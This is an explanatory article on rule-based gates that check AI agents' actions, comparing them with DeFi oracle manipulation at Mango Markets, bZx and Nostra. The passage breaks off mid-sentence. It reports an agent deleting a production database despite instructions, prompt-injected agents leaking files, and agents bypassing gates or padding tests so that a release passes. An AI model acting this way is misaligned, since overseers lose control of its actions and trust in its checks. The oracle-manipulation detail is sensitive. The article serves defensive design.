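# Rule-based checks on AI actions and the data feeds they rely on

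## How a rule-based check on an AI agent's action depends on outside facts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model receives a task in ordinary language and chooses, step by step, the actions to complete it. A customer service agent, for example, may fetch a complaint, look up the customer's account, write a reply and send it. Each step is a call to a tool, such as a database or an email program. The model chooses the steps only as it runs, so two runs on the same task can differ in their actions, their order and their number. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that nobody can therefore verify an agent's behaviour at design time, because there is no single behaviour to verify.

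Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers often put a fixed rule between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes an action, a separate program checks it against the rule and some facts about the world, then allows or refuses it. Engineers call such a program a guardrail, a reference monitor or a policy engine; here, *gate* means any of them. The gate has to get its facts, such as a price, a test result or a count of approvals, from an outside source. Anyone who can falsify those facts can get a harmful action approved even though the rule works as written. Decentralized finance (DeFi), which means lending, trading and similar services run by programs with fixed rules, has lost a great deal of money this way, mostly in public view.

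### Why developers put the rule outside the model

The easiest restraint to put on an agent is a sentence in its instructions. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot stop it once the model has chosen it. Kaptein and colleagues point out that checks inside the agent's own code are also vulnerable, because an agent that can write and run code can in principle write code that bypasses them.

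Plain access control stops an agent from taking actions it has no permission for, such as sending email. But a list of permissions usually doesn't account for circumstances, and many sensible rules depend on them. For example, a rule might allow an agent to release software *if the tests passed* or pay a refund *if the customer owns the order*. A gate needs outside facts to apply such rules.

Experiments support moving the rule out of the model, though agents then complete fewer harmless tasks. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, asked an agent to summarise a document in which they had planted an instruction to send top-secret files to an outside address. With only a prompt forbidding such leaks, the agent sent the files in all five trials. With a gate outside the model, it sent them in none, under any of three configurations, and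 it still completed the harmless version of the task. Five trials with one small model are weak evidence about rates, but on AgentDojo, a larger benchmark of planted instructions, the gate cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also cut the share of harmless tasks that agents completed, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on simulated customer service with five models. Without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. With it they executed none, which was guaranteed because the same rules define what counts as a violation. A more informative measure came from having the largest of the five models judge every episode, including its own, against the benchmark's full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the gate and 5.6% with it. This measure is rough because the model graded some of its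 own work, but some of the episodes still flagged with the gate probably broke parts of the policy that nobody had turned into rules.

### The gate as a function of action and reported state

The gate is a function *G*(*a*, *r*) of the proposed action *a* and the reported state *r*, which is everything the gate reads from outside itself. It returns either allow or refuse, and it is deterministic, so the same *a* and *r* always give the same result. Engineers can therefore replay any past decision and prove theorems about the rule. Sankar and colleagues wrote a computer-checked proof that their gate allows a call only when the formal meaning of the rules permits it.

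Let *w* be the true state of the world, and suppose the rule is perfect, so that *G*(*a*, *w*) is the right decision for every action *a* in every state *w*. The gate doesn't receive *w*. It receives a report *r* and computes *G*(*a*, *r*), so its decision can be wrong when *r* differs from *w*. Because the gate is deterministic, it repeats any such error whenever the same input recurs in the same state of the world, but determinism does nothing to ensure that the report is accurate.

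A lending contract shows this with numbers. It is a program that lends dollars to anyone who deposits collateral, meaning assets that secure the loan, and it allows a loan of up to 70% of the collateral's reported value. For *n* tokens at a reported price *p*, the gate allows a loan *L* if

*L* ≤ 0.70 × *n* × *p*.

Under a rule that lets borrowers take up to 70% of their collateral's reported value, a borrower who deposits 1,000 tokens at a reported price of $1 each can borrow $700. At a reported price of $100 each, the same rule allows $70,000. If the tokens are really worth $1 each, the borrower can keep the $70,000 and abandon collateral worth $1,000, and the lenders lose $69,000.

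Small errors do less damage, because the contract lends less than the collateral is worth. The loan stays fully covered as long as the reported price is no more than about 1.43 times the true one (1 ÷ 0.70). For example, a reported price of $1.40 allows a loan of $980 against tokens worth $1,000. Designers can choose settings that allow for such errors. *Analysis of DeFi Oracles*, a paper on the Bank of Canada's website, presents a tool that searches for settings under which a DeFi contract stays safe when its price input is "skewed". But to stay covered when the reported price is 100 times the true one, the contract could lend at most 1% of the reported value. That would be $10 on those 1,000 tokens when the price is correct, and hardly anyone would borrow on such terms.

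In the second example, a deployment gate lets an AI agent release a company's software only if the tests passed, two people approved and no serious vulnerability is open. In a similar case study by Palumbo and colleagues, the gate requires security checks before a coding agent can push its changes. The gate in our example relies on three entries in the reported state, with no margin for error. If the record shows two approvals when only one person has approved, the gate can allow a release it should have refused.

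Published gates for agents are more elaborate, but their guarantees also depend on accurate outside data. The gate built by Sankar and colleagues bases its decisions on the proposed call, evidence that a trusted adapter derives from the live database, and the history of earlier calls. Its guarantee holds if the observations faithfully reflect the environment and every consequential call passes through the gate. Palumbo and colleagues call these conditions faithful observation and complete mediation. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) lists a gate's sources of state among its "explicit trust dependencies". In its model, each snapshot represents a set of states that the world might be in. The model assumes that the sources provide snapshots whose sets include the true state, and the gate does not establish this.

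Missing facts are easier to handle than false ones. A gate fails closed if it blocks an action when a fact is absent or in doubt, and fails open if it lets the action through. Which one happens can depend on how a rule is worded. Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a logic language that treats whatever it cannot derive as false. A lost record therefore leads to refusal under the rule "refuse unless there is an approval", but a scanner that never ran can lead to a release under "refuse if there is an open vulnerability". Sankar and colleagues treat missing data as an error that blocks the action, whatever the wording. Neither precaution helps when a feed reports a price of $100 for a $1 token, because the report is present and well formed, though wrong.

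### A bad rule, an uncovered proposal, a false fact

A gate can approve a harmful action because its rule is bad, the rule does not cover the action, or a fact it relies on is false. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based checker for agents' tools, similarly states that a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact can each produce an incorrect decision.

If someone had typed 170% instead of 70% in the lending contract, it would lend out more than the collateral is worth, even with accurate prices. A gate enforces a bad rule like this as strictly as a good one. The risk of a bad rule grows when a language model translates written policy into formal rules. Palumbo and colleagues warn that such a translation may omit a clause or misstate a condition, and they require validation before anyone deploys it.

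Some proposed actions are not covered by any rule. The deployment gate has a rule for releases, for example, but none for changing a setting in software that customers already use, which may have the same effect. An action may also bypass the gate altogether. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email instead of using the supervised email tool. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves that its gate excludes every action that violates the encoded policy, but notes that it does not claim the policy is complete. Developers can instead have the gate refuse everything that no rule expressly permits, and it then also blocks actions whose effect it cannot model, such as general shell commands. Such actions made up 13% of the blocked calls in one benchmark that Sankar and colleagues ran.

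A rule can be sound and cover the proposed action, yet rely on a reported fact that is false. Sometimes the fact is stale, meaning it was once true but no longer is. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a remote authority that withdraws a permission while the gate still holds the older record. Everything inside the gate is consistent, but a check against current conditions would refuse the action.

After an incident, investigators can tell these causes apart by running the rule again with the true facts. If the rule now blocks the action, the facts were at fault. If it still allows the action, the rule was bad or did not address that kind of action. If there is no decision to replay, the action bypassed the gate. The distinction matters because fixing one cause does not fix the others. For example, even a flawless proof about the 70% rule does not correct a false price. Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues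 (2025), in *SoK: Root Causes of $1 Billion Loss in Smart Contract Real-World Attacks*, reviewed 71 academic papers and argue that the field remains fixated on programming bugs, which leaves a gap between what researchers study and what caused the largest real losses.

The replay does not always give a clear answer. "Value" in the lending rule could mean the price of the last trade or the amount that selling all 1,000 tokens would bring. If the two differ, a report can be true in one sense and false in the other, and whether to blame the reported fact or the rule that relied on it is a matter of judgment.

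### Smart contracts, oracles and liquidation

In DeFi, the lending program is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules. A blockchain is a shared database to which a network of computers adds records without deleting old ones. Those computers all run the same contract and must agree on the result, so they need identical inputs. If a contract could look up a price on a website, two computers might fetch it at slightly different moments and get different prices. Eskandari and colleagues (2021) explain in *SoK: Oracles from the Ground Truth to Market Manipulation* that contracts therefore use only data that is already on the blockchain or arrives in the transaction itself. To use outside facts, a contract needs a data feed called an oracle, a service that regularly delivers those facts to the blockchain.

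Users who trust an oracle to supply data still have reasons not to let it run the whole service. Eskandari and colleagues argue that supplying data requires less trust than executing everything. A respected institution that would never operate a lending business may also agree to publish a figure, and users can replace a bad oracle more easily than they can rebuild the system around it.

Lending contracts such as Compound and Aave pool deposits, and anyone can borrow from the pool against collateral. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (Gogol, Killer et al., 2024) names liquidation as the major risk of this kind of lending. Liquidation is the forced sale of collateral when its reported value falls too low for the loan. It also passes through a gate that depends on a reported price. Suppose the contract permits liquidation once the debt exceeds 80% of the collateral's reported value. Someone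 who owes $700 against 1,000 tokens is safe until the reported price drops below $0.875. A false report of $0.50 would force a sale even if the tokens had lost no value. Prices reported too low therefore harm borrowers, while those reported too high harm lenders.

### The path of a fact to the gate

A fact goes through several stages before a gate can use it, and an error can enter at any of them. The stages are similar in both examples.

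| Stage | Price of the collateral | Test result for a release |
|---|---|---|
| World | What buyers would pay for the tokens | Whether the software works |
| Source | An exchange's record of trades | The log of the test program |
| Aggregation | One price from several reports | One "passed" from many tests |
| Signing | Reporters sign the price | The test system signs the result |
| Transport | A transaction carries it to the blockchain | A message carries it to the release system |
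| Verification | A program checks the signatures and the time | A program checks the signature and the software version |
| Gate | Loan up to 70% of reported value | Tests, approvals and vulnerabilities |

*From Creation to Exploitation* (Eshghie, Jafari and Artho, 2024) describes the same journey as a lifecycle. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) summarises its five stages. *Creation* is the collection of raw data, and *submission* is the delivery of each reporter's observation to the blockchain. *Consensus* combines the observations into one value. *Election* determines which reporters may take part, a step the table leaves out, and *elimination* removes reporters who leave or misbehave. According to this summary, Eshghie and colleagues drew nine methods of attack from seven real cases and found that election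 was the most frequent target. Seven cases are too few to rank the stages with confidence, but an attacker who becomes an accepted reporter does not need to compromise anything further along the data's path.

If an exchange's records are wrong, or someone alters them in storage, later stages will pass the error along even if they work correctly. The usual protection is aggregation, which combines several reports of one fact into a single value. The median of five reports stays close to the truth when two of them are wildly wrong, provided the other three are sound and independent. Reports are often less independent than they look. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, notes that a system can be decentralized only in name, and can fail because its reports share exchange data, cloud infrastructure or a reporting committee.

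An attestation is a digitally signed statement that some fact holds. The signature shows who issued the statement and that nobody has changed it since. With an ordinary secure web connection, only the computer receiving the data can check that it is authentic, and that computer cannot prove to a third party, such as a smart contract, what it received. Eskandari and colleagues describe several systems that can provide this proof. One of them, Town Crier, fetches web data inside a protected area of a processor, so its users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Developers of gates for AI agents have also begun to ask for signed evidence.

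Oracles take time to deliver data, and they differ in what triggers a delivery. In a push system such as Chainlink, as Xiong and colleagues explain, reporters send a new price when it has moved by more than a set threshold or when a fixed interval has passed. In a pull system such as Pyth, reporters sign prices outside the blockchain, and a user brings one in when a transaction needs it. Pull systems are faster but less simple for developers. In both systems, the price on the blockchain trails the market, and a contract that does not check when a price was reported may act on an outdated one.

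The last stage is the verifier, a program or service that checks a report before the gate accepts it. It can confirm that the right keys signed the message, that the format is correct and that the time is recent. These checks don't establish whether the token is worth $1 or $100, so the verifier depends on the earlier stages for that. Even after engineers strengthen every stage, they still have to assume that somebody, such as an exchange, a majority of reporters or a chip maker, is honest and correct. This remaining assumption is the residual trust.

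### What evidence from DeFi can show about gates for agents

DeFi offers an unusually good record of how these arrangements fail. As Gogol and colleagues point out, its transactions and contracts are publicly verifiable, so outsiders can often recover both the value a contract received and the decision that followed. Some contracts allow later upgrades, but the rules are fixed at the moment of decision, so outsiders can rerun them with the true facts. Companies that keep their agents' logs private rarely allow this. DeFi also faces real attackers, whereas researchers write the attacks in a benchmark themselves. It held assets worth about $200 billion within two years of its take-off, and people who found a weakness could steal money.

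One limit of the comparison is that lending contracts read prices, which many parties can observe independently, while an approval exists only as an entry in a company's own database. There may be no second source to compare that entry with, so defences that combine several reports may not work for approvals. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), for instance, read the same stored data as the agent they check.

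The comparison with DeFi is also limited because whoever proposes an action there is typically an outsider with a financial motive, whereas an AI agent works inside the organisation. The agent may do harm by mistake or because planted text has steered it, and it may be able to write to the records that the gate reads. For example, a coding agent with access to the test files could change the tests that decide whether its own release goes out.

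## A true market price that one trader had moved: Mango Markets, 2022

On October 11, 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million from Mango Markets, a lending and trading service on the Solana blockchain. His collateral was worth very little once he stopped trading. He had raised the price by buying on the exchanges that the data feed followed, so the feed was reporting a real market price and nobody had tampered with it.

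### What the rule counted as collateral

Mango let users trade perpetual futures, contracts with no end date whose holder gains or loses as the price of an asset moves. One of the assets was Mango's own token, MNGO. Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two accounts and used one to sell futures on roughly 488 million MNGO to the other, at a little under four cents per token. He had not gained anything yet, because one account would lose whatever the other made.

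He then bought MNGO itself. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, alleged in a January 2023 complaint that he bought it on three exchanges whose prices fed Mango's oracle, and that the price rose more than thirteenfold in half an hour. In its first public account, on Twitter, Mango reported a rise of five to ten times within minutes and an oracle price above 15 cents. It also said the oracle providers were not at fault, since their feeds had worked as intended.

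Mango's lending rule added up an account's assets at reported prices, including the profit on open futures, and subtracted its debts. The user could borrow as long as enough was left over. For the account that had bought the futures, the profit was

488 million × (*p* − $0.038),

where *p* is the reported price of MNGO. Each extra cent added $4.88 million. At 15 cents the profit came to about $55 million, and at 50 cents, roughly thirteen times the starting price, it would have been about $225 million. On figures like these the gate let Eisenberg withdraw nearly everything that other users had deposited and that Mango had available to lend.

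His other account owed the profit, but it held about $5 million and had lost as much as the first had gained. When the buying stopped, the price of MNGO fell back, and the two accounts could not cover the debt to depositors.

The reported price was an accurate record of recent trades, but nobody would have bought hundreds of millions of MNGO tokens at close to that price. A limit on how much anyone could borrow against one thinly traded token would have kept the loss small, even if the feed had reported the same prices.

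Mango's token holders, who governed the service by vote, approved a settlement under which Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million as a "bounty". They also agreed not to pursue a criminal investigation, but their promise did not bind the government, and federal agents arrested him in December 2022.

### Had anyone told the program something false?

Eisenberg argued in his defence that he had used the service as its code allowed. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes him calling the affair a "successful and legal trading strategy". In April 2024, after a one-week trial and about a day of deliberation, a Manhattan jury found him guilty on all three counts, which Blockworks' *Crypto trader convicted in $110M Mango Markets fraud trial* lists as commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

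On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the whole verdict, for two different reasons. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Federal prosecutors must try a crime in a district where an essential part of the conduct happened, and the government pointed to two links to New York, both described in Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025). A vendor working for AscendEX, one of the exchanges where Eisenberg had bought MNGO, had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation. An investor in Poughkeepsie had also tried and failed to withdraw MNGO while the price was distorted. The judge held that neither was an essential part of what Eisenberg did.

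That part of the ruling did not decide whether the trades were lawful. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted at the time that the Justice Department could prosecute the two vacated charges again.

The judge went further on wire fraud and acquitted him. Besides the venue problem, he found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that mattered to the decision to hand over the money. Prosecutors had alleged two such statements.

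One was an implied promise to repay. Prosecutors said Eisenberg had pressed a button marked "borrow" with no intention of returning anything. Subramanian answered that Mango had no terms of service and had never required users to promise repayment. The only basis for a promise was the button's label, and the designers could as easily have written "access collateral". He found no evidence that using the function created any obligation.

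The other was an implied statement that the collateral was valuable. The judge's reasoning on this point bears directly on gates. Mango measured the collateral's value itself instead of asking borrowers, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue". A person who types a false income into a loan application has lied to the lender's software, while Eisenberg changed the market price that Mango's software read, without entering any price himself.

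According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), what Mango's code allowed was relevant to conduct on Mango, because the code helped to define what users there could expect of one another. The court did not find it relevant to Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges, where people trading MNGO had never agreed to Mango's rules. It judged those purchases by their effect on the wider market. This conclusion is narrower than "code is law", the view that whatever a contract's code permits is allowed.

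The government appealed the acquittal, which it could do because the jury had convicted and a win on appeal would restore that verdict without a second trial. In a brief filed on December 22, 2025, which DL News reported, prosecutors argued that the judge had ignored critical evidence. They wrote that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes repayment, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers they must pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they had repaid the loan. They also denied that automated lending made the case special, because banks use programs to approve loans too, and people controlled Mango's program and could pause it, as they did after the loss.

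Deceiving a lender through its software is still deceiving the lender, as the comparison with a bank suggests, and few people would want the law to say otherwise. The comparison is weaker for the collateral, because it assumes that a deception took place, which is what the parties dispute. The user guide is not enough to settle the valuation question, since it concerns what borrowers owed and not what MNGO was worth.

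In a second, later Manhattan case, prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking $25 million in 2023 from automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, the brothers' bait transactions drew the programs into buying tokens that were hard to resell, and an invalid signature caused software called MEV-Boost to reveal the contents of a pending block, which the brothers then changed. The jury could not agree on a verdict. At a hearing in early 2026, the defence relied on Eisenberg's acquittal. Prosecutors replied that this case was different because MEV-Boost's published specifications described it as designed to prevent such changes, and its makers had fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

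Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on November 16, 2026. She found that the government had not shown any material misrepresentation, and observed that the transactions did not take place on a regulated market whose rules forbade them, according to the Reuters report *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* in The Jerusalem Post. She added that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or moral.

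Neither decision binds other judges, but anyone who runs a gate should hesitate to rely on fraud law to deter an outsider who changes the underlying facts without lying. Written terms of service might have changed part of Subramanian's reasoning, but they would not have changed the gate's decision.

### bZx and the flash loan

Eisenberg needed about $10 million to open his positions, and more to buy MNGO. Two incidents at bZx, a lending service on Ethereum, had already shown that a trader could do something similar with almost no money. They happened within four days of each other in February 2020.

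The traders used flash loans. A flash loan requires no collateral, because the borrower has to repay it within the same blockchain transaction. A transaction can contain many steps, and the blockchain records either all of them or none. If the last step does not repay the loan, the network discards the earlier steps too, including the loan itself. The lender runs almost no risk of default, so it can offer very large sums for a small fee. These loans have ordinary uses, such as evening out prices between two exchanges. But because of them, a designer cannot assume that only a rich attacker can move a market, at least when the contract reads the price within the same transaction.

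In the first incident, bZx itself made a purchase large enough to push the market price to about three times its normal level, and the trader profited by selling at the inflated price outside bZx. A programming error caused the contract to skip a check that should have refused the trade, so the fault lay in large part with the rule.

The second incident is the closer precedent for Mango. bZx took the price of sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar, from a single on-chain exchange. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the trade. The trader took a flash loan of 7,500 ether, Ethereum's currency, and spent 900 of it on that exchange, which more than doubled the reported price of sUSD. The trader then posted about 1.1 million sUSD as collateral, and bZx lent 6,796 ether against it. At the rate the trader had paid for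 most of those tokens, the collateral was worth about 4,100 ether. After repaying the flash loan, the trader had some 2,400 ether left, then worth around $640,000.

bZx's lending check ran as written this time. It compared the loan with a price that the borrower had set a moment earlier. Qin and colleagues calculated returns above 500,000% for the two attacks, because the traders' own outlay was little more than transaction fees.

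### Averaging the price over time

bZx read a spot price, the price at which an asset trades at a given moment. On many blockchain exchanges it comes from a pool of two assets that anyone can trade against. In the simplest design, the contract keeps the product of the two amounts constant, and the spot price is their ratio. A pool with 1 million tokens and $1 million has a spot price of $1. If someone adds $1 million, the pool must give out 500,000 tokens to keep the product the same. It then holds $2 million and 500,000 tokens, and the spot price is $4.

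In general, multiplying the price by *m* takes (√*m* − 1) times the dollars already in the pool. Market depth protects a price because this sum grows in proportion to the pool. But depth alone is a poor defence of a spot price, since a trader can borrow the money, move the price, use the distorted price and trade back in one transaction, and pay only the fees.

A time-weighted average price, or TWAP, counts each price for as long as it lasted:

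TWAP = (*p*₁*t*₁ + *p*₂*t*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*t*ₙ) ÷ (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ).

Here *p*₁ is the first price in the period, *t*₁ is how long it held, and so on. If a token trades at $1 for 29 minutes and then at $100 for one minute, the spot price at the end is $100, and the 30-minute average is (29 × $1 + 1 × $100) ÷ 30 = $4.30.

Uniswap, the exchange that did most to popularise these averages, records the price at the start of each block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to the blockchain together. Raising and restoring the price within one transaction does not affect the average, so a flash loan alone cannot move it. The attacker has to leave the false price in place until the next block, and other traders can meanwhile profit at the attacker's expense by selling tokens into the pool at the inflated price.

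Under the 70% lending rule from the introduction, loans stay covered until the reported price reaches about 1.43 times the true one. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a 30-minute average covers 150 blocks. To raise that average to 1.43 times the true price within a single block, a trader would have to push the spot price to about 65 times its true level. The table shows how much money a trader would need to put into a pool of the simple kind, before fees.

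| Price the contract reads | $1 million on each side of the pool | $10 million on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Spot price | $195,000 | $1.95 million |
| 30-minute average, moved in one block | $7.1 million | $71 million |

In the smaller pool, if others trade the price back to normal, the attacker loses about $6.2 million of the $7.1 million. A designer can compare that loss with the most the contract would lend. The attack is unprofitable if the contract holds $2 million, but may be profitable if it holds $50 million.

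For some time developers assumed that the cost of an attack rises in proportion to the length of the average. Uniswap's documentation, for instance, equated the cost of moving a one-hour average by 5% with the losses from holding the price 5% too high in every block for an hour. *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) questioned this assumption and described a single-block attack that costs less than earlier analyses had supposed. The reason may be that, under the pool's formula, the money needed grows with the square root of the price, so one extreme price can cost less than many moderate ones. In the smaller pool, an attacker could double the 30-minute average by holding the price at $2 for all 150 blocks, losing money to other traders in each block, for a total of about $18 million. Raising the price to $151 for a single block would have the same effect on the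 average and lose about $10 million.

Their other result is more troubling. The attacker loses money because other people can trade before the attacker restores the price. Whoever assembles a block chooses which transactions go in it, so a party that controls two blocks in a row, alone or with others, can raise the price at the end of the first and restore it at the start of the second before anyone else can trade. This avoids most of the loss, though the attacker still needs the capital. A party that assembles 10% of Ethereum's blocks has about a 1% chance of getting any given pair of consecutive blocks, or roughly one pair every 20 minutes.

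Uniswap's developers replied later that year, in *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake*, that manipulation would remain prohibitively expensive in deep pools whose funds are spread over a wide range of prices. The two positions are compatible, because averaging multiplies the protection a market already gives, and a thinly traded market gives little. In April 2022 the lending service Inverse Finance lost about $15.6 million although it used a time-weighted average, which came from a thinly traded pool and covered a very short period.

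The kind of average also matters. Newer Uniswap pools use a geometric mean, which multiplies the prices and takes a root instead of adding and dividing. One block at $100 among 149 at $1 gives an arithmetic mean of $1.66, enough to break the 70% rule, but a geometric mean of only $1.03. The geometric mean gives less protection against a brief price drop. One block at a single cent lowers it by 3%, compared with less than 1% for the arithmetic mean.

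Using an average price probably wouldn't have saved Mango by itself, because Eisenberg made real purchases on several exchanges and the price stayed high for many minutes. If a price jumps from $1 to $13 and stays there for ten minutes, its 30-minute average rises from $1 to (20 × $1 + 10 × $13) ÷ 30 = $5. Eisenberg would have had to keep buying for longer, at greater expense, and Mango's staff would have had more time to notice. But a gate using that average would still have valued the token at five times its earlier price.

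Averaging also delays the contract's response to real price changes. Suppose the token in the lending example really falls from $1 to $0.50. After ten minutes the 30-minute average is still about $0.83, and the contract lends 70% of that, or $0.58, on a token that sells for $0.50. For the first 17 minutes, a new loan can exceed the value of its collateral. Liquidation is late too. The borrower who owes $700 against 1,000 tokens should face a forced sale once the price drops below $0.875, but the average takes seven and a half minutes to fall that far, and the collateral is by then worth only $500.

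Averaging a price over a longer period makes it harder to manipulate but slower to reflect real changes, and no averaging period avoids both problems. Designers can reduce this tradeoff by using two prices. Mango's later version valued collateral for new loans at the lower of the current price and a slow-moving one, and valued debts at the higher. A sudden rise or fall therefore doesn't let anyone borrow more, but honest borrowers can borrow less whenever the market moves. Other designs take the median of several sources or cap how fast a reported price may change, and these have also had failures.

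### How often prices are manipulated

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted 41 oracle manipulation attacks on DeFi services in 2022, with losses of about $386 million. The Mango loss accounts for more than a quarter of that sum, so yearly totals reflect one or two large cases as much as they reflect how common the problem is.

The evidence for 2026 is mixed. One study finds that flash-loan attackers are moving from price manipulation to other flaws, while one industry count shows price manipulation rising. Both can be true because price manipulation doesn't require a flash loan, and Eisenberg did it without one. Flash loans can also fund attacks that exploit programming errors unrelated to prices.

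Suppose there are 40 flash-loan attacks in one year, 30 of which manipulate a price, and another 10 price manipulations by people using their own money. The next year there are again 40 flash-loan attacks, but only 15 manipulate a price, while manipulations by people using their own money rise to 35. Price manipulation through flash loans has halved, but total price manipulation has risen from 40 cases to 50. The spread of price averaging could explain such a shift, because averaging stops attacks that begin and end in one transaction but only makes manipulation more expensive for someone with capital and patience. However, this is a guess about causes, and incident counts can't confirm it because they leave out failed attempts and rise when there are more services to attack.

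The deployment gate has the same weakness if the agent can change the numbers the gate checks. Suppose the gate requires 99% of tests to pass, and 10 of a program's 100 tests fail. If the agent can add tests, it can write 900 trivial ones that pass, so that 990 of 1,000 pass overall. Every result is genuine, but the pass rate is now weak evidence that the software works. The pass rate would be better evidence if the gate counted only tests that the agent cannot add, change or remove.

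## Averaging a false price with a correct one: Nostra, September 2026

In September 2026, Nostra, a lending service on the Starknet blockchain, let one account borrow about $3.5 million against collateral that was probably worth a few hundred dollars. Nostra's check relied on a price roughly halfway between a correct quote of less than a cent and a false one of about $99. Hardly anyone had traded at that price, whereas the trader at Mango had to buy enough MNGO to raise its price on exchanges that other people used. Combining several reports is the usual protection against a false one, but it works only if there are enough reports and they don't share the same error.

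### What Nostra, Pragma and outside analysts have said

Nostra announced on September 17 that a manipulated oracle price for its own token, NSTR, had let one account borrow roughly $3.5 million in six other currencies. It had already halted lending, borrowing, withdrawals and liquidations, and promised a post-mortem. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), an article on a site that covers DeFi thefts, reported on September 23 that the market was still closed and the post-mortem had not appeared. None seems to have appeared since.

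Pragma, the oracle provider that supplied the price, says it had warned Nostra beforehand that the NSTR feed was high-risk.

The public account of the method comes from outside analysts who worked from blockchain records. BlockSec, a security company, found that the attacker had opened a new NSTR trading pool with little money in it. A small purchase there raised the quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99. GeckoTerminal, a website that tracks prices on blockchain exchanges, appears to have used this pool as its reference for NSTR, and its quote appears to have entered Pragma's feed.

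An independent researcher known as Sprunky then decoded the prices that Pragma had recorded. The first was a correct quote from AVNU, a Starknet trading service. The false quote, derived from GeckoTerminal, followed 10 minutes and 40 seconds later. Sprunky calculated that the loan relied on a price about 8,306 times the market rate, and that the NSTR backing the loan was really worth about $421.

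These figures are consistent with a simple average of the two quotes. If the correct price was 0.6 cents and the false one $99, the average is about $49.50, some 8,250 times the correct price. The $421 figure is less certain. Multiplied by 8,306, it is about $3.5 million, almost exactly the size of the loan, but lenders normally lend less than the reported value of the collateral. The borrower may therefore have deposited somewhat more than $421, though still a trivial sum.

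Trackers put the value of all NSTR in circulation at about $550,000 that morning, less than a sixth of the loan. At a correct price, the gate would have blocked the loan even if the borrower had deposited every token in circulation. A limit on how many dollars anyone could borrow against NSTR would have contained the loss, as it would have at Mango, but a limit on the number of tokens deposited probably would not have, because the $421 deposit was less than a thousandth of the tokens in circulation.

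According to Rekt, Nostra had a similar problem in March 2025, when it stopped users from borrowing against two other tokens after its oracle overstated their value about threefold. Nostra admitted that it had no backup source. That error is about twice as large as the 70% lending rule from the introduction can absorb.

### Mean, median and the number of reports

The two simplest ways to combine reports are the mean, which is their sum divided by their number, and the median, which is the middle report when they are put in order. Suppose three sources quote a token at $100, $101 and $10,000, and the last quote is false. The mean is about $3,400 and the median is $101. A lender that allows loans of up to 70% of a token's price would lend up to $2,380 against a token worth about $100 if it used the mean, and up to $70.70 if it used the median.

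Adding more sources doesn't protect the mean from a false report, because a single report can be as large as its sender likes. If 99 sources report $100 and one reports $1 million, the mean is about $10,100. The median is still $100, and would be even if the false report were $1 billion.

Without the $101 quote, only $100 and $10,000 remain, and there is no middle report. The usual convention is then to take the midpoint of the two, which makes the median $5,050, the same as the mean. It therefore matters little whether Nostra had chosen the median or the mean.

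A designer could take the lower of two quotes instead of averaging them. That would have stopped the Nostra loan, but it would let anyone who can falsely lower one quote force liquidations. No formula can identify which of two conflicting quotes is false without other information, such as last week's price.

Taking the median of 2*f* + 1 reports protects against up to *f* false ones, because the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest reports. When the reports are sorted by size, the median has *f* reports on either side. If it were higher than every honest report, it and the *f* reports above it would all be false, making *f* + 1 false reports, one more than the limit. The same reasoning applies if it were lower than every honest report.

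For one false report, *f* = 1 and the gate needs three. Two reports can't guarantee a good median if either might be false.

False reports can still move the median within the range of honest reports. Suppose three honest sources report $99, $100 and $102, and an attacker controls two more. If both false reports are very high, the median is $102, and if both are very low, it is $99. This hardly matters when honest sources agree closely. In a thin market, where honest quotes may differ by 30%, the attacker can move the median to either end of that range.

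### Why agreement between computers takes more

The argument about the median assumes that everyone works from the same list of reports. A smart contract can provide that list because every report arrives on the blockchain. Asymmetric Research's *All Roads Lead to Panic* (2026) explains that Pragma works this way, with reporters sending raw prices to a contract on Starknet that combines them.

Many other oracles combine reports before sending them to the blockchain, which saves fees. The computers in such a network, called nodes, must first agree on which reports to use, and a dishonest node can send different values to different nodes. To tolerate *f* dishonest nodes, the network needs 3*f* + 1 or more nodes in total, at least when messages can be delayed by an unknown amount of time.

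To see why, let *n* be the number of nodes. No node can wait to hear from all *n*, since the *f* dishonest ones may never answer. It has to act once it has heard from *n* − *f*, counting itself. Any two honest nodes that do this have at least

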